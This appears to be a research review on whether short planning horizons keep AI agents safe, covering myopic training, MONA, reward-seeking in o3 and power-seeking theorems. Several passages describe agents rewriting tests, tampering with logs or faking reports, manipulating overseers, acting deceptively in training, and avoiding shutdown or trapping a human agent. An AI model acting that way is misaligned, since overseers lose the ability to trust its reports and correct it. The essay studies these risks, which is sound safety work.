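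Hubinger agrees that the AI would have to reason about the distant future, but he calls it myopic because of its goal. His example is an AI that tries only to give the answer that HCH would give. HCH is an imaginary process in which a person answers a question with the help of copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on. The AI would need to think as far ahead as HCH does, but only to get the answer right. A historian can similarly work out what Napoleon should have done at Waterloo without wanting him to win. Hubinger argues that such an AI would have no reason to deceive anyone unless HCH itself would do so.

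Hubinger's critics replied that this moves the problem into HCH. Any process good enough at planning to solve very hard problems will consider deception among its options, and an accurate copy will do the same. Hubinger would choose a process that wouldn't deceive, and he wants an AI to imitate it because people would be far too slow to run it themselves. He concedes that HCH is probably not capable enough for the most important tasks and suggests more powerful objectives. Yudkowsky expects that accurate copies of people will arrive many years too late, and that inaccurate ones will kill everyone if they do enough work. Hubinger agrees that merely training a model to behave like a person wouldn't be safe. He thinks the hardest part is getting a model that really has imitation as its goal.

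The conservation law convincingly describes what a powerful AI has to think about, but it doesn't determine what the AI wants. It does rule out the simplest hope, that an AI could be very useful on long tasks and safe because it never thinks about the future. MONA is consistent with the law, since the overseer supplies much of the foresight. But a MONA agent gives up moves like AlphaGo's Move 37, because its plans can reach only as far as the overseer can follow.

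### Whether short-horizon systems would be enough

Limiting AI to short planning horizons may be acceptable if few valuable tasks need long plans that people can't follow. Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* that most of AI's power will come from systems with short-term goals. These systems would produce work that people can judge on its own merits, such as a program, a bridge design or a scientific paper. By contrast, nobody can confidently assess a company's long-term strategy until the company has followed it, perhaps for years.

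They expect AI to surpass people at software engineering, hacking and much of science, but they see diminishing returns to intelligence in long-term strategy. Like Heninger and Johnson, they think chaos limits how far ahead anyone can usefully forecast. They compare two imaginary firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run entirely by AI, and don't expect the all-AI firm to have an overwhelming advantage. An AI adviser can explain that selling a product at a loss will win market share, but an AI chief executive whose strategy was too intricate to explain would need the board's blind trust, and the strategy might fail as soon as something unexpected happened.

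Barak and Edelman also cite Swedish men's scores on army entrance exams. Doctors averaged 7.4, while chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 but earned three times as much. Jobs with longer horizons therefore seem to need less raw intelligence. One reply was that these executives are still well above average, that they rely on long experience, and that boards don't always pick the best candidate. Their high pay might even mean that small differences in ability matter a great deal. The scores are of little use for estimating how much a far more intelligent planner would gain.

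The essay also supports MONA less than it first appears to. Barak and Edelman count a month-long project to build a payments system as short-term work, because people can judge the system when it is finished. But training an agent on that final judgment gives it a month-long training horizon, which is what MONA avoids. Barak and Edelman also wrote the essay when reinforcement learning had achieved little outside games and other simple settings. Companies now use reinforcement learning to train coding agents for much longer jobs. This work fits the essay's prediction about where AI would be useful, because people can still judge it at the end, but it also gives companies a reason to train on longer tasks.

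Another reply is that a company may end up training an AI over longer horizons even if it only wants short tasks done well. It can train a coding agent by having reviewers judge the code without running it, or by running the code and watching what users do in the first hour. Running it is much more informative, especially once the agent is a better engineer than its reviewers. But it also rewards the agent for hiding problems, for instance by tampering with logs or faking user reports. The company may discover this weeks later and use it in training as an example of what not to do. This extends the training horizon from an hour to several weeks.

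One commenter doubted that businesses would let this go on, because a misaligned AI mostly hurts the company that uses it, as a dishonest employee would. Others expected companies to train away the failures they could see and assume the problem was solved. The outcome probably depends on how much performance a company gives up by judging work on paper rather than by its results. In Barak and Edelman's comparison, a firm with a human chief executive competes against one run by AI. It would also have to compete against firms with human chief executives that train their AI engineers on results.

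## Whether training on short-term reward gives an AI short-term aims

A company could resist that competition and train its coding agent only on immediate feedback. That would shorten the training horizon, but the company needs the agent to have a short goal horizon, so that it doesn't weaken tests today for some benefit next month. Researchers have argued for years about whether a short training horizon produces a short goal horizon.

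### Ngo's case against myopic training

In 2020, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training has major drawbacks and doesn't by itself prevent long-term plans. As in MONA, the overseer's score for each action has to include a forecast of its consequences. Ngo calls the score for action a in situation s the approval function, M(s, a).

Myopic training makes the overseer's job much harder. When an agent sends an email in ordinary reinforcement learning, the overseer can give it a reward of 0 and reward the agent later if the reply shows that the email worked, but in myopic training the overseer has to judge the email immediately. AlphaGo learned from who won each game, and Ngo thinks it would have been delayed by years or decades if its overseers had first had to understand the merits of each move.

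He then argues that the extra work achieves little. Suppose the overseer predicts perfectly, so that the approval for an action equals the optimal Q-function, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and plays as well as possible afterwards. In the earlier example, rewriting a test lost 1 unit of reward at once and gained 5 units twenty steps later, for a net value of +3.09 at γ = 0.99. A myopic agent trained on the Q-function gets the whole +3.09 immediately, so it still learns to rewrite the test even though its training horizon is only one step. It may even learn to predict its approval by working out what will happen in twenty steps, which is long-term reasoning.

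The conversion also works in the other direction. Any approval function M is the optimal Q-function of some long-term reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next situation and the maximum is over the next actions a′. One step after the agent rewrites the test, the best available approval is 4.13, so R = 3.09 − 0.99 × 4.13 = −1, which is the original immediate cost. Every myopic set-up therefore has a long-horizon twin with the same best behaviour.

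The equivalence assumes that the agent can't interfere with its own training. If it can raise its feedback at some later step, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it a reason to work toward that step, but myopic training gives it almost none. Ngo accepts this but doubts that an agent would find such a trick by chance, because even basic precautions make the training code hard to get into. He thinks an agent that managed it would probably have intended to, and the problem would be where that intention came from, though he calls this part of his argument very speculative. Coding agents have since learned to exploit their tests, which are part of the reward process, so finding a trick by trial and error now looks more likely than it did in 2020.

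An agent might also manipulate the overseer. Ngo imagines one that writes bestselling novels a paragraph at a time and plans to put pro-AI propaganda in one of them. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book. If the prediction is detailed enough, it includes the propaganda, which sways the overseer into giving the first paragraph a higher score. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but Ngo thinks it would be useless for tasks like building a rocket, where the overseer has to know months ahead which nuts and bolts will matter.

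Ngo doubts that myopic training is a good way to get agents that don't pursue long-term consequences, though he doesn't object to such agents. He would rather add some myopic supervision to a training process based mostly on results.

### Shah's reply about small errors

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, agreed with much of this. He accepted that giving approval would be a serious handicap if people could specify rewards correctly, and that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward. He also agreed that myopic training isn't particularly likely to make a generally intelligent system think myopically.

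He argues for approval because people make mistakes. A small mistake in a long-run reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, and he thinks a small mistake in approval is unlikely to. For example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game's score circled to collect points and never finished the race. A person who judged each action would not have approved of the circling. Shah largely agreed that a person handing out rewards would have stopped it too, but he thinks people are better at judging actions than at setting rewards.

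Errors in a long-term reward might matter more than errors in the approval given to each action, because they can add up over many steps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they believe will help them get it. Suppose designers give the coding agent 0.01 units per step for each password it holds, because passwords are often useful. With a discount factor of γ = 0.999, holding one password indefinitely is worth 10 units, which is more than a task worth 1 unit. If the approval for each action is instead wrong by at most 0.01, the agent will always choose an action within 0.02 of the best one.

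But if the overseer calculates approval by adding up the same faulty reward over the predicted future, the approval for taking a password is also 10 units too high. Ngo's answer is similar. In his example, an overseer approves of whatever will lead to more berries, and the agent learns to acquire anything that helps it collect berries. Shah replied that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world for berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that the same overseer could equally well give the agent a negative reward.

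Shah and Ngo concluded that they mainly disagreed about whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Shah thinks people mostly rely on habits and rules of thumb. Most people reject killing one person to give his organs to five others, and Shah doubts that they reach that judgment by predicting outcomes. Ngo thinks people naturally consider outcomes, and that an overseer has little else to judge by when an agent proposes a new kind of strategy.

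Each conceded a point. Shah agreed that an overseer training a more intelligent agent would probably have to judge by consequences, though he thinks the overseer could plausibly stay ahead with help from AI. Ngo accepted that an overseer could watch a whole attempt before approving or disapproving of each action. This removes part of the handicap but also makes manipulation easier, as Farquhar and colleagues later found in their MONA experiment, where the hacking returned when approval depended on results.

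Ngo's formula is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than he wanted. As one commenter noted, every policy, even one that acts at random, is the best one for some reward function. The reward function that matches an overseer's approval may be one nobody would have thought to write. In the MONA example, approval favoured honest tests, while the ordinary reward favoured weak ones. Myopic training can therefore change what an agent learns to do, as Shah argued, but neither he nor Ngo thinks it can be relied on to change what the agent wants.

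In the same discussion, Abram Demski, who has tried to define myopia precisely, said that sorting training methods by surface features, such as whether they add up rewards over time, isn't very meaningful, because an agent trained to copy a long-term planner step by step can end up doing what the planner does. He suggested defining myopic training as training in which small errors in the feedback rarely cause huge errors in the outcome. A discount factor of 0 doesn't ensure that errors stay small in this way. If an agent imitates HCH, an imaginary process in which a person consults copies of themselves, separate random errors in HCH's answers would do little harm, but a mistaken belief about human values that spread through all the consultations could do a great deal. Demski didn't know how to turn this into an exact definition.

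### Deception by an agent that doesn't care about the future

Even if training did produce a myopic agent, one with no interest in the future, it might still engage in the most worrying kind of deception, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Such an agent would seem to have no reason to do this, because it means giving up something now for a later gain, but *Open Problems with Myopia*, by Mark Xu and Evan Hubinger, describes several ways it might happen.

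The test case is a button that gives the agent 1 unit of reward in this episode and takes away 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode should press it. If the agent refrains, it is giving up reward now to avoid losing more later, as a deceptive agent would.

A clever myopic agent may refrain from pressing because it expects its earlier selves to reason as it does. If it presses, they have probably pressed too, and it gets 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, they have probably refrained too, and it gets 0. Refraining therefore leaves it 9 units better off, even though it doesn't care about its successors. Philosophers and decision theorists call this reasoning superrationality.

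An agent may also be unsure which time step it has reached. Suppose the button takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000. If the agent thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past step 1,000, it loses more than it gains on average by pressing. Similarly, an AI that can't tell training from real use might behave deceptively in both, because it may already be the version that benefits from the deception.

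The third problem involves two buttons. STOP ends everything and gives the agent 1 unit. DEFERENCE costs it 1 unit and gives 10 units to the agent in the previous episode. STOP looks obviously better, but the agent may press DEFERENCE because it suspects that its predecessor is simulating it to decide whether it should exist. Xu and Hubinger worry that an AI in real use might defer to the aims of its past versions for the same reason.

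Finally, an agent can be myopic about the wrong thing. An agent whose only aim at each moment is "do not press the button" never looks ahead and never presses it. Any sequence of actions fits some short-term goal, so knowing that an agent is myopic doesn't prove that it is safe. Xu and Hubinger doubt that this problem will matter much in practice, because a goal like "do well at training" seems more complicated than most of the goals that training would reward.

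Their first suggestion is a deliberately dumb decision theory. An agent using it would always betray its copies, never question who it is or where it is in time, and never change how it reasons. Causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes, comes close, but an agent using it may notice that it would do better by reasoning another way and rewrite itself. One commenter felt a sense of doom about relying on AIs that are smarter than people in most ways and dumb in a few chosen ones. He also guessed that making such AIs would be about as hard as aligning them.

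The first three problems arise only in agents that can reason about their copies, their simulations or their place in time. Toy agents can't do this, so testing them would miss all three problems. So if myopia makes weak agents safe, it may stop working at some higher level of capability, even with the same planning horizon.

### An early experiment with one-step rewards

An agent can act as if it cared about later reward without any clever reasoning. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* with an agent that played the prisoner's dilemma against its own past self. The agent's reward depended on its current action and the one before it.

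| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a unit and raises the next step's reward by one unit. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. With γ = 0, training should reinforce only immediate reward and produce an agent that defects. Defection is the right answer in this test because cooperation means that later reward has affected an agent whose designers wanted it to consider only the present.

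Plain REINFORCE, a basic method that makes rewarded actions more likely, almost always passed the test. Large populations often failed it when Krueger and colleagues added a second layer of selection called population-based training. This method trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Cooperators earn more over time, so they survive this selection even though nothing in their own training rewards cooperation.

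Population-based training failed even when it selected after every step, so the longer view can't be the whole explanation. The other cause is that an agent that cooperates now has probably just cooperated, and therefore tends to have a high reward now. Krueger and colleagues separated the two causes. When they used REINFORCE for the outer layer, agents cooperated only if the outer layer added up reward over more than one step. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the higher, failed with no outer layer. With γ = 0, it cooperated around 80–90% of the time in three runs out of five. Because it had mostly repeated its previous action, its estimates for cooperating and defecting stayed close.

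The remedy tested was to rotate the agents through separate copies of the environment, so that the benefit of one agent's cooperation went to the next agent to arrive. This reduced cooperation almost to the level of plain training, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Rotation did not work well in a simulation of a news recommender, where showing people articles changed their interests and drove some of them away. Recommenders with population-based training predicted clicks better but also changed their audience more. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, so a test on weaker ones would not have found it.

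These are early results about very simple agents. The policy in the prisoner's dilemma was a single number, which can hardly be said to have had aims. But developers of large models also select between versions, for example by keeping the one that customers stay with for longest. A team could set γ to 0 in training and still reintroduce a horizon of several months by selecting versions this way.

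### Goals that reach past the episode

In his 2023 report on scheming, Carlsmith calls a goal "beyond-episode" if it concerns what happens after the episode ends. He defines an episode as the period over which training pushes the agent to care about results, which can be longer than the engineers intended. In Krueger's experiment, the engineers intended an episode to last one step, but the outer layer of selection pushed the agent to care about later results.

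Carlsmith describes two ways such a goal could arise by accident. An agent may acquire it before it understands that it is in training, like the coding agent that came to value good code for its own sake. Or the agent may acquire it after it understands its situation. A goal that reaches past the episode then gives the agent a reason to score well, since a good score protects the goal from further training. Training could reinforce that goal because it leads to high scores.

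Training on short-term reward also pushes against long-term aims, because an agent that cares about next month will sometimes sacrifice reward today and be penalised for it. Engineers could deliberately give the agent choices between reward now and benefits later. Carlsmith thinks this is more promising before the agent understands its training, because afterwards it may recognise the test and take the immediate reward despite its long-term aims.

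Developers may also create long-term goals on purpose, or nearly so. They can do this directly by using long episodes. An agent rewarded at the end of a month-long build has good reason to care about the whole month, and it may not stop caring when the month ends. A company can also use ten-minute episodes and score each plan by its predicted effect on profits over the next year. Like Ngo's perfect overseer, this gives immediate feedback about distant results. The agent might learn to produce plans that get high forecasts, or it might come to care about next year's profits. Developers may not be able to tell which from its training scores.

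In a later exchange under *Behaviorist RL reward functions lead to scheming*, one participant said that sneaky ways of gaining power should appeal to an AI only if they pay off within the period that training rewards, which is currently quite short. The other worried that a set-up that seems to produce only short-term desires might accidentally produce long-term ones too. The first agreed, and saw this as a reason to use MONA even though ordinary training is already quite limited in time, but said it supports "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". That seems right, since the routes Carlsmith describes are possibilities and nobody has measured how often they occur in training.

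### What o3 learned to seek

Recent experiments have started to measure what reinforcement learning selects for in large models. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run meant to improve capabilities, with no safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader (whatever scores its output) rewards.

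A model that wants to please its grader behaves the same as one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. To tell these apart, Højmark and colleagues gave two copies of each version opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards and what OpenAI's leadership prefers. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing tasks and the leadership prefers honesty, and the other on documents in which these were swapped. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

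| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version followed the grader far more closely, even though it believed the leadership wanted something else. The trend also appeared, with varying strength, across 14 coding evaluations about harmless style choices, such as which kind of quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two authorities other than the grader, the models' preferences changed comparatively little during training.

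It isn't clear how general this result is. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Both findings could be correct, since the models and their training differ.

The o3 result also doesn't show how far ahead the model's aims reach. Højmark and colleagues note that a model may seek the grader's approval for its own sake, or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. Their measure counts both as reward-seeking, but only the second necessarily involves a goal beyond the current episode. Apollo Research, where much of the team works, includes the second kind of model in *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* because it may be harder to correct through further training. Researchers could perhaps adapt the method by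 giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether an action's benefits come in this episode or only in later ones.

### Which traits training makes more common

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, asks more generally why some traits of a model become more common during reinforcement learning. Its mathematical framework separates the training pressures that change how often a trait appears. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. On every task, a model can practise working out what the grader will reward, whereas it can practise a trick for sorting lists only on sorting tasks. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, gave a similar prediction, though one of its assumptions was that learning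 to do a task directly doesn't help a model do it by thinking about the grader.

A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, the equation gives the change in the average level of a trait z when each attempt is copied in proportion to its success w:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts with more of the trait tend to succeed more. In a small simulation where the experimenters set the correlation between trait and reward, the equation tracked the trait's rise very closely. A trait that no attempt displayed could not spread, even if it would have been useful.

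The same equation suggests how training might affect goal horizons. Suppose an agent pursues aims beyond the episode in 20% of its attempts. If those attempts succeed exactly as often as the others, the covariance is zero and training leaves the share at 20%. Now suppose the agent also takes more careful notes in those attempts, which raises their average success to 0.6, while the others stay at 0.5. After one round of copying, the share rises to about 23%, although only the notes improved the score. Long-term aims could therefore spread under short-term reward, or die out if they came with something that lowered the score.

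Neither van der Weij's framework nor the o3 experiment gives that covariance for goal horizon. To estimate it, researchers would first need to identify which attempts involve long-term aims, but an agent that expected to be retrained would have a reason to hide those aims.

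## Whether longer planning gives more reason to seek power

Suppose an agent acquires aims that reach months ahead. An aim may be harmless in itself, such as keeping the payments system running. But the agent will be better able to keep the system running next month if the agent is still switched on, has plenty of computing power and holds the right passwords. An agent trying to crash the system would find the same things useful.

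The philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, stated in 2012, is that some aims, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal. Intelligent agents with very different goals are therefore likely to pursue them. Resources tend to bring benefits later, so a longer goal horizon seems to give an agent more reason to want them. If so, keeping horizons short is a safeguard. The mathematics supports this link between longer horizons and power-seeking when an agent must give something up to gain power, but not in every environment.

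### Power as average success across many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Their agent moves between states, such as the squares of a maze, and its goal is a reward function R that gives each state a number. To find the power of a state s, take many reward functions at random. For each one, work out V*(s, γ), the largest discounted sum of rewards that a perfect agent could collect starting from s. Subtract R(s), which the agent gets merely for being there, then average over all the reward functions and rescale:

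POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

The rescaling converts total reward into reward per step, so power doesn't grow just because the agent counts more of the future. If each state's reward is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of ½. If the agent can move on its next step to whichever of two states it prefers and stay there, its power is ⅔, the average of the higher of two such rewards. With three states to choose from, its power is ¾, and with n states it is n/(n+1).

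The main theorem compares two actions. Suppose going left leads to one lasting outcome, while going right lets the agent choose between two. If the outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3 in some order, right is better in four of the six possible orders. More generally, suppose the options on the right include a copy of the options on the left. If a reward function makes left strictly better, swapping each left-hand state's reward with that of its copy makes right strictly better. Every reward function that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, and if the right also has useful extra options, some that favour right can be left without a partner. "Most" reward functions favour keeping options open in the sense that, among all the ways of assigning the same rewards to the states, right is better at least as often as left.

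This holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but the copy must also match in timing. If the agent can settle somewhere on the left after one step, it must be able to settle in the copy after one step. Few environments meet this condition. It easily fails for shutdown, because an agent that shuts down reaches its final state at once, while the alternatives may take many steps to reach.

For shutdown, Turner and colleagues rely on a second theorem, about an agent that maximises its average reward over an endless future (γ = 1). That average depends on where the agent ends up, not on how long it takes to get there. Shutdown is a single final state, and staying on usually leaves several others open, so most reward functions favour staying on. In Pac-Man, a player who dies stays on one "game over" screen, while a player who survives can settle into thousands of other patterns. Most reward functions therefore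 favour survival, although few of them resemble the game's normal score.

So the shutdown result concerns an unlimited horizon. Power changes smoothly with γ, so an action that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it at values close enough to 1. But the action that leads to more power is not always the one more likely to be best. In one environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a state with a power of ¾ and another to a state with a power of ⅔, yet the second action is best for two-thirds of random reward functions. They conjecture that perfect agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents.

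### What changes as γ rises

Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), analyzes both ends of the range of the discount factor γ. At γ = 0, a state's power is the average of the best reward the agent can get on the next step, so only its immediate options count. If rewards are independent and random, and each action leads with certainty to a different state, every action is equally likely to be best. In that case, any preference for keeping options open can appear only as γ rises.

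As γ approaches 1, the ranking of states by power eventually stops changing. But if the agent can get from every state to every other, all states have the same power at γ = 1, because the agent can always return from a dead end without losing anything that matters at that horizon. At long horizons, the importance of a loss therefore depends on whether the agent can undo it. A coding agent loses little when somebody revokes its password if it can ask for a new one, but permanent shutdown takes away everything it could have done later.

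A longer horizon can even reduce power. Turner gives the example of a state that offers two options for the next step and a single fixed outcome after that. Its power falls from ⅔ at γ = 0 to ½ at γ = 1, because the choice affects a smaller share of the total reward as γ rises.

A simple choice shows when a longer horizon gives an agent more reason to seek options. One action leads on the next step to a lasting outcome worth a per step. The other leads to a junction worth 0 for one step, and then to the best of three lasting outcomes. All four values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Counting from the next step, the first action is worth a/(1−γ) and the second γm/(1−γ), where m is the best of the three. The agent prefers the junction when

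γm > a

For a given m, the chance of this is γm, because a is uniform. The average of m is ¾, so the overall chance is 0.75γ. That is 7.5% at γ = 0.1, 50% at γ = ⅔ and about 74% at γ = 0.99. It can't exceed 75%, because the best of the four outcomes is behind the junction only three times in four.

This result depends heavily on the junction's value being 0. Turner's thesis includes a similar choice in which the junction's reward is also random and two outcomes lie behind it. The chance of preferring the junction is then (3+γ)/6, which rises only from 50% to 67% as γ goes from 0 to 1. Patience therefore makes much more difference when the agent has to give something up to gain options than when it doesn't.

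Real power usually takes more than one step to acquire. If the agent earns nothing for k steps and can then choose the best of n outcomes, the chance that it prefers this route is

γᵏ × n/(n+1)

Suppose the route opens up 99 outcomes. A weak agent needs 50 steps to get there and a more capable one needs 5.

| γ | Effective horizon | Chance of seeking power if it takes 50 steps | Chance if it takes 5 steps |
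|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 0.5% | 58% |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 60% | 94% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 94% | 99% |

With a short horizon (γ = 0.9), the weak agent almost never finds the detour worthwhile, but the more capable agent prefers it more often than not. As with MONA, a limit on the horizon is therefore safe only up to some level of capability.

Capability can also change which action gives an agent more power. In another example from Turner and colleagues, going left leads to two outcomes that are easy to find. Going right leads to three, but reaching two of them requires picking exactly the right action from an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, going left gives an agent a power of ⅔ whether or not it knows those actions. Going right gives it ½ if it doesn't know them and ¾ if it does. Someone who tested only the weaker agent would therefore expect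 power-seeking agents to go left.

### Two agents in a maze

Those calculations involve one agent, but a company cares more about whether an AI gains options at people's expense. Harris and simonsdsuo (2022) studied this in *Instrumental convergence*, using a maze of 31 squares and two agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI. The human agent first learned the best policy for each of many random reward functions while alone in the maze. Those policies then stayed fixed while the AI learned its best response to each, because a powerful AI would probably learn much faster than a person. The two agents' rewards were independent, so neither had a built-in incentive to help or harm the other.

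At γ = 0.1, both agents had the most power at junctions and the least in dead ends. The human also had less power when the AI had more options. In one position, the human's power was 0.680 with the AI in a corridor and 0.653 with the AI at a junction. At γ = 0.99, nearby junctions mattered less and central squares mattered more.

Harris and simonsdsuo then computed the correlation between the two agents' power across all their joint positions. A negative correlation means positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other. They computed it under two rules. One let the agents share a square, and the other didn't, so each agent could block the other.

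| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a square | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents can block each other | −0.45 | −0.45 |

Longer planning does not always sharpen conflict. Under the first rule the conflict is milder (less negative) at the longer horizon, and under the second it is −0.45 at both horizons. That value has a different cause at each horizon. The short-sighted agents both lost power when they stood next to each other, so they shared an interest in keeping apart. The far-sighted AI had the most power where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor.

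Evidence of this trapping option appeared fairly abruptly somewhere above γ = 0.9, which surprised Harris and simonsdsuo. A researcher who extrapolated from tests at γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would have had no warning of it. This is a problem for bounded guarantees, because a smooth trend below H₀ needn't continue just above it.

But the evidence is thin. The paper gives no results for the values in between, and it describes its findings as anecdotal examples, not a systematic study. The correlations also compare how valuable positions are to each agent, not how often the AI traps anyone.

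### From random goals to trained agents

The agents in the theorems choose perfectly and have random goals, while companies build agents with neither property. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that real agents seldom see everything relevant to a task, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions. They also say that they don't yet understand when agents that seek power in their sense take it from others, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power. But they expect the main conclusions to carry over to more realistic agents.

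The theorems also don't apply directly to the training horizon that engineers set, because γ describes how the agent itself weighs the future and so measures its goal horizon. An agent that somehow learned month-long goals under myopic training would still have the reasons to seek power that come with a month-long goal horizon.

Turner's thesis drops the assumption that the agent chooses perfectly. He considers decision-making procedures that people can direct towards different outcomes by changing parameters, and proves that a wide range of them tend to seek power. The more power is at stake, the larger the share of parameter settings that lead the agent to seek it. Useful training methods often fit this description, since a company wants to train the same kind of model to do many different things. But the result is still about the share of possible settings, and a company doesn't pick its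 settings at random.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, deal with training more directly. They consider all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and assume it learned one of them. They then put the agent in a new situation where it can shut down or avoid shutdown. Training doesn't determine how the agent values states it never reached, so the swapping argument still applies to those states. Krakovna and Kramar prove that the agent is likely to avoid shutdown, under some simplifying assumptions.

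This answers part of the complaint about random goals, because many goals remain possible even after designers choose the training rewards. A month-long project also gives an agent more chances to meet an unfamiliar situation than a ten-minute fix. But the proof holds only if the remaining goals are spread fairly evenly, and training may favour some of them heavily. A model that has learned to accept correction in thousands of familiar cases could well accept it in a new one. We need experiments, rather than a count of possible goals, to find out how models extend what they have learned.

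### How much the thesis can predict

Even when an agent's goals are random, it isn't always clear which option offers more power. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can choose from, where a lottery gives each possible final outcome a probability. If one position offers every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If it offers improvements in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. This applies to survival, at least roughly, because an agent that survives can usually still choose to do nothing. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking by power can predict what an agent with random goals will do.

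His proof compares two kinds of influence. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one of them, which makes the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 25%, which leaves the other nine at about 8.3% each. An agent that hates one outcome and is happy with the rest does better with the first option, because it can avoid that outcome for certain. An agent that loves one outcome and doesn't care for the rest does better with the second, which gives it a 25% chance of that outcome instead of 11%. Which option offers more power therefore depends on the agent's goal.

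The difficulty mostly disappears if an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Nearly any goal-directed agent would find that attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney contrasts this with a world of many competing agents, where nobody can hope for such control and trying to get it is risky. The thesis may predict little in such a world. It is therefore most informative about very capable agents, which are also the most dangerous to test by trial and error.

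His agents care about final outcomes however long they take to arrive, so the argument doesn't cover an agent that heavily discounts the future. The junction formula shows what discounting and risk add. Near-absolute power opens up so many outcomes that n/(n+1) is almost 1. If the attempt takes k steps and succeeds with probability q, and failure is worth nothing, the chance that a random agent prefers to try is then about

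q × γᵏ

An agent with a 10% chance of success would rarely try to gain power, however patient it was. As AI becomes more capable, its chance of success is likely to rise and the time it needs to succeed is likely to fall. A short planning horizon protects people less against an agent that can succeed quickly.

Seeking power also doesn't always mean taking it from somebody. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would go along with anything the others suggested. Each has absolute power over the toppings, and nobody is worse off for it. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to each other, and people probably wouldn't defer to a misaligned AI.

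### From wanting power to taking it over humanity

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) thinks that arguments for catastrophe need a much stronger claim than the instrumental convergence thesis provides. An agent may not pursue power even when power would help it achieve its goals, and an agent that does pursue power may not want enough to disempower humanity permanently. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals could be restrained in the same way. A random reward function rules this out, since it is no more likely to protect people than to harm them.

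He also argues that a theorem about shutdown doesn't support the step the argument needs, which is that an AI would want to take over. The theorem may suggest that an AI already determined to take over would resist being switched off. Power-seeking, as Turner and colleagues use the term, can include seeking power in order to save the whales.

His most original objection adds a "Dreamland" to their example. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep, and an agent that enters can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem most reward functions favour entering it. If real agents would behave that way, developers could remove the danger by offering them a Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see that counting one sheep is much the same as counting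 another, then counting states, which the shutdown argument relies on, is a poor guide to what the agent will do.

The second half of this dilemma is convincing. An agent that cares about the payments system has no use for many extra options that don't affect it, and the number of states in a model depends partly on how finely the modeler divides them. But the objection is weaker against the practical worry about resources, because we can see without counting states that more computing power helps with many different jobs.

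In the example Thorstad uses, the agent has to pass through an entrance before it can settle in either room, so neither room contains a copy of immediate shutdown with the same timing. The theorem therefore doesn't show that survival is favoured over shutdown at every discount factor γ below 1, as Thorstad presents it, which is why Turner and colleagues needed a separate result at γ = 1. This correction strengthens part of Thorstad's case, because it means the theorems give even less reason to expect an impatient agent to resist shutdown.

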